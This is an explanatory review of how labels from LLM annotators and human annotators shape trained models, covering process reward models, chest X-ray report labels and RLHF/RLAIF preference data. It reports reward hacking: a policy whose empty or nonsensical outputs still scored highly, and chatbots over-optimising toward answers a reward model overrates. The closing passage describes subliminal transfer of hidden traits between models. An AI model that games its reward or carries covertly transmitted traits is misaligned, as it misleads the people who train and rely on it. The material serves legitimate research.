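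Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. They then measure the probability an LLM assigns to these signs, instead of asking it for a verdict. The LLM processes about 13 marked solutions together, so earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The student learns to choose the error positions that make the signs most probable. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 48, compared with 37 when the same LLM scored each solution separately. The method needs a safeguard because the LLM also assigned high probabilities when every solution had its error marked in the same place.

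Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second student on the same PRM800K solutions but with the human labels, which removes the difference in solutions that complicates the Qwen comparison. The two students were about equally good at picking the best of eight answers (60.1% without human labels and 60.0% with them). But eight other process reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes any of these models.

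The two students differed much more as rewards for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight mathematics model collapsed within 50 rounds of training when its only reward came from the student trained on human labels. Another model that collapsed produced empty or nonsensical outputs, which the reward model still scored highly. When the reward came from the student trained without human labels, the mathematics model finished training with no sign of collapse. A different 7-billion-weight model did eventually collapse with this reward, but later, and its answers shrank to a single sensible step. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Gan and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on human labels made a poor reward. Accuracy was 59.2% before training and 59.0% after, compared with 63.0% when the reward was simply whether the answer was right.

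Most of these results come from ProcessBench, which uses solutions written by open models from 2024. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses stronger models' answers to recent, open-ended problems, and people spent over 500 hours labeling the steps. The larger of the Qwen team's two released models, with 72 billion weights, scored an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Many open-ended problems ask for a proof and have no single final answer to check, so Monte Carlo labels are not available and either people or an LLM judge must label the steps.

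## Chest X-rays labelled from written reports

In most of the earlier cases, the annotator and the student model received the same input, but in radiology the annotator usually labels a radiologist's report and the student is trained on the X-ray.

Hospitals store each chest X-ray with the report a radiologist wrote for the patient's doctor. Paying specialists to label hundreds of thousands of old images would be very expensive, so developers extract labels from the reports using hand-written rules, a trained text classifier or an LLM. The student, an image model, then learns to predict those labels from the image alone.

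The extractor can misread the report, for example by labelling "no evidence of pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The report can also differ from what an expert would label on the image, because radiologists leave out findings that the doctor already knows about or doesn't need, and they write with the patient's history and earlier X-rays in mind. A better extractor can correct misreadings, but it can't restore a finding the radiologist left out.

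### Report labels and image labels

ChestX-ray14, released in 2017, contains 112,120 images labelled by a program that searched the reports for keywords and negations. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, reviewed 50 images for each label and counted the label as correct if the finding was even plausibly visible. Only 70% of the "cardiomegaly" (enlarged heart) labels were correct by this standard, although the dataset's creators had reported 100% precision for this label. They had compared labels with reports from another dataset, not with images.

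Some errors were misreadings. Of the images labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The pneumothorax labels had a precision of 90%, but 80% of the positive images contained a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. An image model could score well on these labels by detecting the drain, but miss patients not yet treated.

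*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 images with labels from a more careful set of rules. The CheXpert labeller marks each finding as "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", and leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it. A later labeller, CheXbert, replaced the rules with a BERT model trained on reports.

The CheXpert test set allowed researchers to measure how much report labels and image labels differ without using an extractor. One radiologist labelled 500 reports, and five others labelled the matching images by majority vote. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared the two sets of labels in *VisualCheXbert*. The range of kappa values for their agreement depends on whether uncertain report labels count as matches.

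| Finding | Kappa | Positive on image only | Positive in report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.51 to 0.61 | 11 | 65 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 0.34 to 0.49 | 26 | 49 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.29 to 0.34 | 101 | 15 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) | −0.01 to 0.46 | 75 | 31 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened heart and central chest) | −0.05 to 0.10 | 223 | 5 |

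Whether the report label or the image label is the positive one depends on the finding. In intensive care, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed, so the report label is negative. Radiologists who have seen earlier X-rays may describe fluid as "decreased" or "nearly resolved", which makes the report label positive, while someone who sees only the latest image finds too little fluid to label.

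Most of the 223 cases of enlarged cardiomediastinum probably come from a labelling rule. The radiologist who labelled the reports was told to mark only the most specific finding, so when a report mentioned cardiomegaly, the radiologist left the broader category, enlarged cardiomediastinum, blank, and blanks counted as negative. The radiologists who labelled the images marked both.

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison on 650 studies from Cambridge, with the same two radiologists labelling the reports and the images separately. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), the two radiologists agreed closely when labelling reports (kappa 0.94), but the report labels agreed much less with the image labels (kappa about 0.22). For pleural effusion, kappa between report and image labels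 was about 0.55. Labels extracted perfectly from the reports would therefore still differ substantially from the image labels.

The image labels are also an unreliable standard. When the two radiologists labelled images, their kappa was 0.67 for pleural effusion and 0.15 for atelectasis. Fytas and colleagues argue that image labels record only what is visible on the X-ray, while report labels record an interpretation informed by the patient's history, and that neither is better for every purpose. Report labels also depend on which part of the report the annotator reads. In 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, labels from the "Findings" section and the "Impression" (summary) had an average kappa of only 0.31.

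### Why an image model can be better than its labels

Image models can work even when their training labels differ this much from the image labels. In Irvin and colleagues' test on five findings, the image model matched the radiologists' image labels at least as well as the extracted report labels did for every finding except atelectasis. This was true even when the researchers counted every uncertain report label as correct.

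The likely reason is that the student isn't given the patient's history. Two X-rays can look the same while only one report mentions an effusion, because only that patient had an earlier X-ray showing it. The student can't learn to tell these cases apart, so the mismatches are close to random for it and largely average out, unlike mismatches that depend on something visible, such as a chest drain.

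This also helps explain when better extraction improves the image model. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same network separately on labels from three labellers and tested it on the 500 CheXpert studies with image labels. The average AUC was 0.84 with labels from either CheXpert or CheXbert, counting uncertain labels as negative, and 0.88 with labels from VisualCheXbert.

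VisualCheXbert is a text model that predicts from a radiologist's report how an expert would label the image, rather than extracting what the report says. Its developers first trained it to reproduce an image model's predictions, then fitted a small regression to radiologists' image labels. About two-thirds of the average gain in AUC over CheXbert came from enlarged cardiomediastinum (0.73 to 0.85) and atelectasis (0.76 to 0.84), two findings on which reports and images differ greatly. For pleural effusion, AUC fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90. The comparison may favour VisualCheXbert, because the regression was fitted on the same 500 studies used to compare the two models.

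More accurate extraction can help considerably when the old labels are poor. In *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023), a pneumothorax detector reached an AUC of 0.858 when trained on labels from rules, 0.939 with labels from a trained text classifier and 0.934 with manual labels.

### MAPLEZ: an open-weight LLM as the extractor

In *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024) tested whether an image model trained on an LLM's labels performs better than one trained on labels from older labellers. Their labeller, MAPLEZ, uses SOLAR-0-70b, an adaptation of Llama 2. They could run it on local machines, which matters because MIMIC-CXR's terms restrict the use of cloud-based LLMs.

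MAPLEZ asks the LLM about one finding at a time and requires short answers. It labels each finding as present, absent, not mentioned, uncertain or "stable". "Stable" means the report compares the finding with an earlier X-ray without stating whether the finding is present. MAPLEZ also extracts a probability and, for findings that may be present, a location and severity.

The researchers compared the labels with their own labels for 350 MIMIC-CXR reports and with radiologists' labels for 506 other MIMIC-CXR images. The table gives the F1 scores.

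| Finding | CheXbert, report labels | MAPLEZ, report labels | CheXbert, image labels | MAPLEZ, image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Oedema | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Consolidation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The two labellers are about equally accurate on these reports, but both agree much less with labels made from the images. Part of that drop reflects disagreement among radiologists. On 109 images each labelled by five radiologists, individual radiologists averaged an F1 of 0.46 against the majority of three others, while MAPLEZ, using only the reports, scored 0.56.

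Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues then trained image models on MIMIC-CXR with each labeller's output. They tested the models on four datasets that radiologists had labelled from the images, ranging from about 500 studies to more than 24,000. The table shows AUC. "Basic" is a version of MAPLEZ with yes/no labels only, simpler prompts and no location training. It counts "stable" findings as present.

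| Test images | CheXpert labels | CheXbert labels | MAPLEZ, basic | MAPLEZ, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, from ChestX-ray14 | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.842 |
| Pneumothorax, from ChestX-ray14 | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| Several findings, from MIMIC-CXR | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| Several findings, from CheXpert | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Weighted average | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.923 |

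The full version raised the weighted average by 0.011 over CheXbert, but the basic version by only 0.003, so most of the gain depended on the extra information and how the researchers used it. Training on probabilities instead of yes/no labels, leaving out "stable" findings, and teaching the model where in the chest each finding was all helped. The basic version's gain probably understates the value of the LLM's reading, though, because its prompts and its treatment of "stable" also made the labels worse.

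The benefit is clearest for pneumonia, where about half of the gain remains in the basic version. But more accurate labels did not always produce a better model here either. Adding synonyms to the prompt raised MAPLEZ's F1 on consolidation from 0.60 to 0.95 in 200 ChestX-ray14 reports, yet the image model trained on labels made without the synonyms was slightly better at detecting pneumonia (0.845 against 0.842). Its labels came from MIMIC-CXR reports, where the synonyms made much less difference.

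For pneumothorax, CheXbert's labels agreed better than MAPLEZ's with radiologists' image labels (F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.76), but the full MAPLEZ model detected the condition slightly better. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that MAPLEZ's mistakes were on borderline cases or that the extra training information made up for them. The basic version scored lower, which fits the second explanation. The F1 scores come from ChestX-ray14 reports, which none of the image models had trained on, so they may not reflect the quality of the training labels.

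### How "cannot exclude" changes what the model flags

Radiologists often hedge in their reports, so labelling rules have to account for hedged phrases. An older labeller treated "exclude" followed by a finding as a negation, so it labelled "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. The CheXpert labeller has a separate rule that labels this phrase as uncertain. Since an image model usually needs a yes or a no, researchers then convert the uncertain labels to one or the other, or leave them out.

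For consolidation, the treatment of uncertain labels matters more than the definite labels do. The CheXpert training set has 12,730 studies labelled positive for consolidation and 23,976 labelled uncertain, so counting the uncertain ones as positive raises the share of positives from 6.8% to 19.6%. Many of the uncertain labels come from the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which is labelled uncertain for both findings.

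Suppose that 100 X-rays show a similar hazy patch at the base of a lung. Ten reports name consolidation, 30 name atelectasis, and 60 have "atelectasis versus consolidation". An image model that can't tell these X-rays apart learns the share of positive labels among them:

| Treatment of the 60 hedged reports | Probability of consolidation | Probability of atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.10 | 0.30 |
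| Left out | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Positive | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags none of the 100 X-rays for consolidation if the hedges count as negative and all of them if the hedges count as positive, even though the X-rays and reports are the same.

Irvin and colleagues found that radiologists who reviewed the images often read such hedged cases as atelectasis without consolidation. Counting hedges as positive should therefore improve a model's detection of atelectasis and worsen its detection of consolidation. On 200 studies labelled from the images, AUC for atelectasis rose from 0.811 to 0.858 when uncertain labels changed from negative to positive, and AUC for consolidation fell from 0.932 to 0.899, though the fall was not statistically significant. Changing the labels can also change how many images a model flags, and AUC can miss much of that change.

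Counting uncertain labels as positive can do more damage than random errors would. In Jain, Smit and colleagues' experiment, doing this with CheXpert's labels lowered AUC for enlarged cardiomediastinum from 0.69 to 0.30. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to give higher scores to images without the finding. Random errors would pull AUC towards 0.5 but not below it. A plausible cause is that the labeller also marks phrases such as "heart size is stable" as uncertain, so these became positives, while many images with obvious cardiomegaly had a blank for the broader category, enlarged cardiomediastinum, and became negatives.

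*German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) extracted pneumothorax labels with a sensitivity and specificity above 99%, but an image model trained on them did worse than one trained on manual labels. The paper attributes the difference to converting uncertain labels to positives.

How uncertain labels are counted matters little when reports rarely hedge. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (2025), Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues used GPT-4o to label reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. Counting uncertain labels as positive or negative made no significant difference to the image models, but only 492 of about 87,000 elbow labels used for training and validation were uncertain. GPT-4o also missed many hedges. It found uncertain labels in 48 elbow test reports, while a manual check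 found them in 78.

A developer building a screening tool may want to count hedged findings as positive, since missing a disease can be worse than a false alarm. Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, told GPT-4o to label a MIMIC-CXR report "diseased" if it contained a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". GPT-4o agreed with a radiologist on 92.9% of 210 reports, and the best image model trained on its labels had an AUC of 0.832. The radiologist labelled only those 210 reports, while the test set had about 419 studies, so most or all of the test labels must also have come from GPT-4o. Testing the model against labels from the same source as its training labels can't show whether counting hedges as positive was right.

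### Newer LLMs and the choice of test labels

Newer LLMs can also find mistakes in existing report labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with those of a public dataset of 24,434 chest CT reports and found a kappa of 0.88. In a sample of 97 disagreements, a radiologist agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.

Agreement between LLMs is high but depends on how broad the categories are. In *Med-AR* (2026), seven LLMs labelled 1,000 chest X-ray reports with an average pairwise kappa of about 0.83, which rose to 0.87 when the researchers merged related findings. They used Gemini 3 Flash for the full dataset because it tended to extract more findings than the others. Favouring more findings is itself a labelling convention, and without expert labels the researchers couldn't measure how many of the extra findings were correct.

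Radiologists can check extracted labels against the images, but seeing the labels may sway their judgement, as GPT-4's suggestions did with crowdworkers. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialists saw the LLM's labels alongside each X-ray and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". They were told to choose "agree mostly" for plausible labels even when a finding was subtle or open to interpretation.

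Testing on report labels instead of image labels can also change which image model a hospital would select. Fytas and colleagues ranked image models on both kinds of label. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.96. For consolidation, the model that ranked first on image labels came 13th on report labels.

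## Preference labels from people and from LLMs

For most questions people ask a chatbot, no proof or experiment shows which of two answers is better. Developers therefore ask an annotator to choose, and that choice is the label. They train a reward model on thousands of these labels, then use its scores to train the chatbot. A consistent difference between human and LLM choices therefore affects the reward model first, and then the answers the chatbot gives users.

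### How comparisons train a chatbot

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual method. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model of preference converts the scores of two answers into the probability that an annotator chooses the first:

P(answer 1 chosen) = 1 / [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)]

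If the scores are 1.5 and 0.4, this probability is 0.75. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.29 if the annotator chooses answer 1 and 1.39 if the annotator chooses answer 2. Training widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

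An invented example shows how an annotator's tastes turn into scores. When one of two otherwise equal answers is twice as long, people choose it 60% of the time. When one of them contains a factual error, people choose the other 80% of the time. An LLM annotator treats errors exactly as people do but chooses the longer answer 75% of the time. If each doubling of length adds the same amount to the score, the two reward models learn these values:

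| | Human labels | LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is twice as long | +0.41 | +1.10 |
| Answer is four times as long | +0.81 | +2.20 |
| Answer contains an error | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Four times as long, with an error | −0.58 | +0.81 |

A long answer with an error has a 36% chance of beating a short, accurate one under the human labels and a 69% chance under the LLM's.

In the next stage, the chatbot answers a large set of prompts, and the scores of its answers become the reward in reinforcement learning. With the LLM's labels, quadrupling an answer's length would raise the reward more than correcting an error in it.

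Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts too far from its starting point:

objective = average score − β · KL(new chatbot ‖ starting chatbot)

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. If training goes on too long, the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and people like its answers less even as the scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

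### An early comparison of human and AI feedback

Training a chatbot on human preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the preferences come from an LLM, it is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, and giving harmless answers to users who may ask for something dangerous. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 supplied the LLM labels, and the smallest was the model being trained. Both are long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

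| | Summaries | Helpful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's agreement with human labels (best prompt) | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on LLM labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Result after RLHF | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Result after RLAIF | 71% | 63% | 88% |

Accuracy here means agreement with held-out human preferences. For summaries and helpful answers, the last two rows show how often people preferred the trained model to the starting model. For harmless answers, they show the share of answers that people rated harmless, which was 64% before training.

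The small differences on summaries and helpful answers were not statistically significant. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the RLAIF model's output 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers.

The LLM agreed with human annotators 78% of the time on summaries, slightly above the 73% to 77% that an earlier study had estimated for agreement between people. This comparison favours the LLM, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

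The LLM's 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret. PaLM 2 may have applied the criterion more consistently or given more weight to avoiding harm than people did. The measure also doesn't account for usefulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

A reward model's accuracy was also not a reliable guide to the quality of the model trained with it. Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for labelling summaries. The more detailed prompt produced labels that agreed better with people (78.0% against 76.1%). The reward model trained on those labels was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%), but the final summariser was better. This is only one pair of training runs, but it suggests that developers should have people judge the final model as well as the reward model.

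### Why simulated annotators needed noise

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used LLM labels to simulate human feedback, so that researchers could compare training methods without paying crowdworkers each time. GPT-4 was already a good substitute for a person when measured by agreement with the majority vote of three people. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the vote 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a person outside the vote.

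GPT-4's labels were much too consistent to simulate those of human annotators. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a new label from each source differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found a rate of 35% for people and 10% for GPT-4. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different LLMs and prompts, and flipped 25% of the resulting labels at random. Together, these changes raised the simulated disagreement rate to 43%.

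With human labels, the chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher, the usual sign of over-optimisation. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but GPT-4's labels alone did not. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips, though it also seemed to appear with the flips alone.

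By the formula for symmetric noise, flipping 25% of labels at random lowers an answer's win rate from 80% to 65% and its lead in the reward model's score from 1.39 to 0.62. This would do little damage with unlimited labels, but Dubois and colleagues had comparisons for only 10,000 instructions, so random errors left the reward model with more mistakes for the chatbot to exploit.

The absence of over-optimisation with GPT-4's labels needs a caveat, because GPT-4 also judged the resulting chatbot. If it had a taste that people don't share, the chatbot could have kept moving towards that taste without any fall in its measured win rate. Dubois and colleagues also had people judge several of the chatbots against the same OpenAI model:

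| Training labels | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

The most realistic simulation of human labelling thus produced a chatbot no better than the starting model, while GPT-4's consistent labels produced a clear gain. Human labels still produced the best chatbot, by about two standard errors. Some of that lead may reflect the tastes of one small group, since the crowdworkers who judged the chatbots seem to come from the same pool as those who labelled the training data.

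The noisy pool served its intended purpose, ranking 11 systems almost exactly as the human-based process did (Spearman correlation 0.98). LLM labels can therefore be good enough for choosing between training methods even if they aren't the best labels for training the final chatbot.

### How the question changes the answer

An LLM annotator can choose between two answers or score each one separately. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared these formats for ten LLMs on the three tasks Lee and colleagues had used. Scores matched human preferences more often than choices did in all 28 available comparisons.

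| | Summaries | Helpful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, scores | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, choices | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4, scores | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4, choices | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |

GPT-4 did little better than guessing when it chose the more harmless answer in a pair, but its scores for the same answers agreed with people on almost four in five pairs.

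Part of the gap may come from position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. They averaged the LLM's probabilities over both orders before recording a preference, which offsets much of this bias. By contrast, He and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each order and averaged the results, so every choice determined by position counted as half right. Scoring answers one at a time avoids position bias.

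People's preference labels also depend on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students compared the answers in 720 pairs and also rated each answer separately. With "no preference" counted as a possible result, a student's ratings implied the same result as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. The format also changed which pairs the students disagreed on, and few pairs caused disagreement in both formats.

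Dsouza and Kovatchev then labelled the pairs with small LLMs, counting an answer as preferred if the LLM assigned its wording a higher probability. The LLMs agreed with each other more than the students did, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.75 compared with 0.40. But the LLMs agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other, and the pairs that divided the LLMs were almost entirely different from those that divided the students.

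This contrasts with the political texts, where LLMs and people tended to disagree about the same items. The models here had at most 8 billion weights, and most comparisons were between two versions of the same model. The probability of an answer's wording is also a poor substitute for a judgement of its quality. The high kappa may arise mainly because similar models assign high probability to similar sentences.

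### Length, style, accuracy and refusals

To compare human and LLM preferences directly, researchers would have to train one reward model on human preferences and another on LLM preferences over the same answers, then compare how much each model rewards particular features. Lee and colleagues trained such pairs of reward models, but compared the models' accuracy rather than the features they rewarded.

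Preference labels from people are better documented than those from LLMs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 LLMs, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt, so the analysis could separate differences between answers from differences between prompts or raters. The table shows how the rating changed when one feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

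| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence (few visible defects) | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the largest effect, although the survey of what people wanted from a chatbot did not include it. People rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 89 out of 100 on average, but Chen and colleagues had no measure of whether answers were true. Their closest substitute, a count of numbers and capitalised words, was almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was. People did think longer answers were more factual. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to reward length even though raters believed they were rewarding accuracy.

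These results may not carry over to today's chatbots. The median answer had only 57 words, and a preference for 100 words over 50 doesn't imply one for 1,000 over 500. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and the penalty for refusals was smaller in conversations about controversial subjects.

Like people, LLM annotators seem to reward length, perhaps to a similar degree. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries grew from an average of 132 characters to 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on LLM labels. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate over the starting model by 12 percentage points in both cases. Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers. This evidence covers mostly short texts and LLMs from 2023.

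The format of an LLM's feedback may affect answer length more than whether the feedback comes from people or an LLM. He et al. trained chatbots to be helpful using either an LLM's choices or its scores. The chatbots trained on choices wrote answers averaging 649 to 667 characters, while those trained on scores averaged 185 to 502. The training algorithms also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

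On the harmlessness task, each chatbot trained on this LLM feedback averaged between 29 and 51 characters per answer. Answers that short are probably brief refusals or deflections, which raters in Chen and colleagues' data tended to dislike. But those raters were judging answers overall, while the labels for this task concerned only harm. People and LLMs may therefore appear to disagree about refusals only because their labelling instructions differed.

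### Conflicting safety labels

LLMs also differ from each other in what they label as harmful. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs label chatbot answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. The answers came from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of LLMs gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the answers, and disagreement was common even between models from the same company.

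Oesterling and colleagues infer that each annotator applies an implicit policy, a set of unwritten rules about what makes an answer unsafe. They tried to recover these rules from the labels alone. They first compiled 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", and automatically marked which ones appeared in each answer. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version was a logistic regression with a non-negative weight for each concept, so a concept can count only towards "unsafe". Comparing two annotators' weights should show where their policies differ.

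The method worked in a test where the researchers knew the answer in advance. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models differed in the expected concepts. But for the five LLMs without such instructions, the fitted models mispredicted 17% to 29% of the BeaverTails labels. These error rates are at least as high as most of the disagreement rates the models are supposed to explain. The fitted models can probably identify broad differences between two LLMs, but not why the LLMs differ on a particular answer.

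The paper's evidence on what causes disagreement comes from human annotators. In a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, some annotators marked an answer unsafe because the user's request was harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing. Ratings also differed between demographic groups. Annotators who misunderstand the task need clearer instructions, and an ambiguous policy needs rewriting, but when annotators disagree about values, there may be no single correct label.

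LLMs may disagree for similar reasons, but the experiment doesn't establish this. BeaverTails comes with safe/unsafe labels but no detailed guidelines, so each LLM had to decide many unclear cases on its own. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains a safety classifier on one LLM's labels might never learn that another LLM would have labelled up to a fifth of the answers differently.

### Cost, consistency and written principles

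Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10, while an LLM label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and LLM labels are "low-noise and high-bias".

Suppose people choose a certain kind of answer over its alternative 45% of the time, while an LLM chooses it 55% of the time. For $100, a developer could buy 100 human labels or 10,000 LLM labels. A majority of the human labels would correctly favor the alternative about 82% of the time. A majority of the LLM labels would almost always favor the first kind, and buying more would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. But if the LLM chose the first kind 46% of the time, its 10,000 labels would identify people's preference far more reliably than the 100 human labels.

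The LLM's bias on each kind of comparison therefore matters more than its average agreement with people. Lambert notes, for example, that LLMs tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. An LLM's labels can also transmit traits unrelated to the answers it judges.

Human labels can fairly be called "low-bias" only if the aim is to predict what people will choose. People's preference for long answers is also a bias if the aim is accuracy. Labels from 16 crowdworkers or 33 students also can't represent the preferences of everyone who uses a chatbot.

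LLM labels can be based on written principles, which is a stronger argument for using them than cost alone. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an LLM receives a principle from a written list and chooses the answer that follows it better. Anyone can read the list and object to it, whereas people's choices of "the better answer" come with no comparable record of the reasons.

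More recent work uses rubrics, lists of criteria for judging the answers to a specific prompt. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, where the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. A rubric can also reward brevity, which would counter a general preference for length.

An LLM may not apply a written principle as its author intended, as happened with the shuffled category names in political science. Some principles are also too vague to settle a hard case. Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle that answers should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". To make that precise, the developer has to decide whose understanding of freedom or equality should count, and using a more consistent annotator doesn't settle that question.

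### Dividing comparisons between people and LLMs

A project might use both human and LLM labels, since they have different weaknesses, but simply pooling them may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both together, and the resulting summariser was no better than one trained with human labels alone. Adding LLM labels to expert ones was similarly disappointing for the cybersecurity classifiers.

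Routing sends some comparisons to people and the rest to an LLM. Lambert describes research in which the best mix had people label a set of challenging comparisons and an LLM label most of the data. At his prices, labeling 10,000 comparisons would cost about $1,090 if people labeled 1,000 and an LLM labeled the rest, compared with $10,000 if people labeled them all.

The saving is easy to calculate, but the gain in quality depends on which comparisons go to people. Sending them the comparisons on which the LLM is least certain has two problems. If the two answers are almost equally good, people will be split too, so one more human choice adds little information. And an LLM that confidently prefers long answers would still label the comparisons where its bias does the most damage. When Lu and Smith used small LLMs' uncertainty to select texts for relabelling, it was a similarly poor guide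 to the models' errors.

Another approach is to estimate the LLM's bias and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, treats the LLM's choice probabilities as a substitute for human choice probabilities. It describes a 2026 method that combines many biased LLM labels with a few high-quality human labels and, under stated conditions, provably recovers human preferences. The human labels would presumably have to cover the kinds of comparison on which the LLM is biased. A developer who doesn't know which kinds those are could have people label a random sample of the LLM's comparisons, including those on which it was confident, and check whether disagreements cluster around length, refusals or some other feature.

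## Judges whose unrelated traits reach the student

Comparing the answers an LLM chose with those it rejected reveals its preference for long answers. Other traits can pass between models without leaving anything a reader could notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and delete any output containing anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining sequences never sees the teacher's instructions, yet often becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

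The teacher's instructions seem to change a few of the digits it writes. When the student learns to reproduce those digits, the resulting changes to its weights also affect its answers about animals. In open models, the effect is strong but fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as the training. With an empty system prompt, it rose only to 13%. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect more reliably in OpenAI's models, whose training method is not public.

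### When the judge only picks between lists

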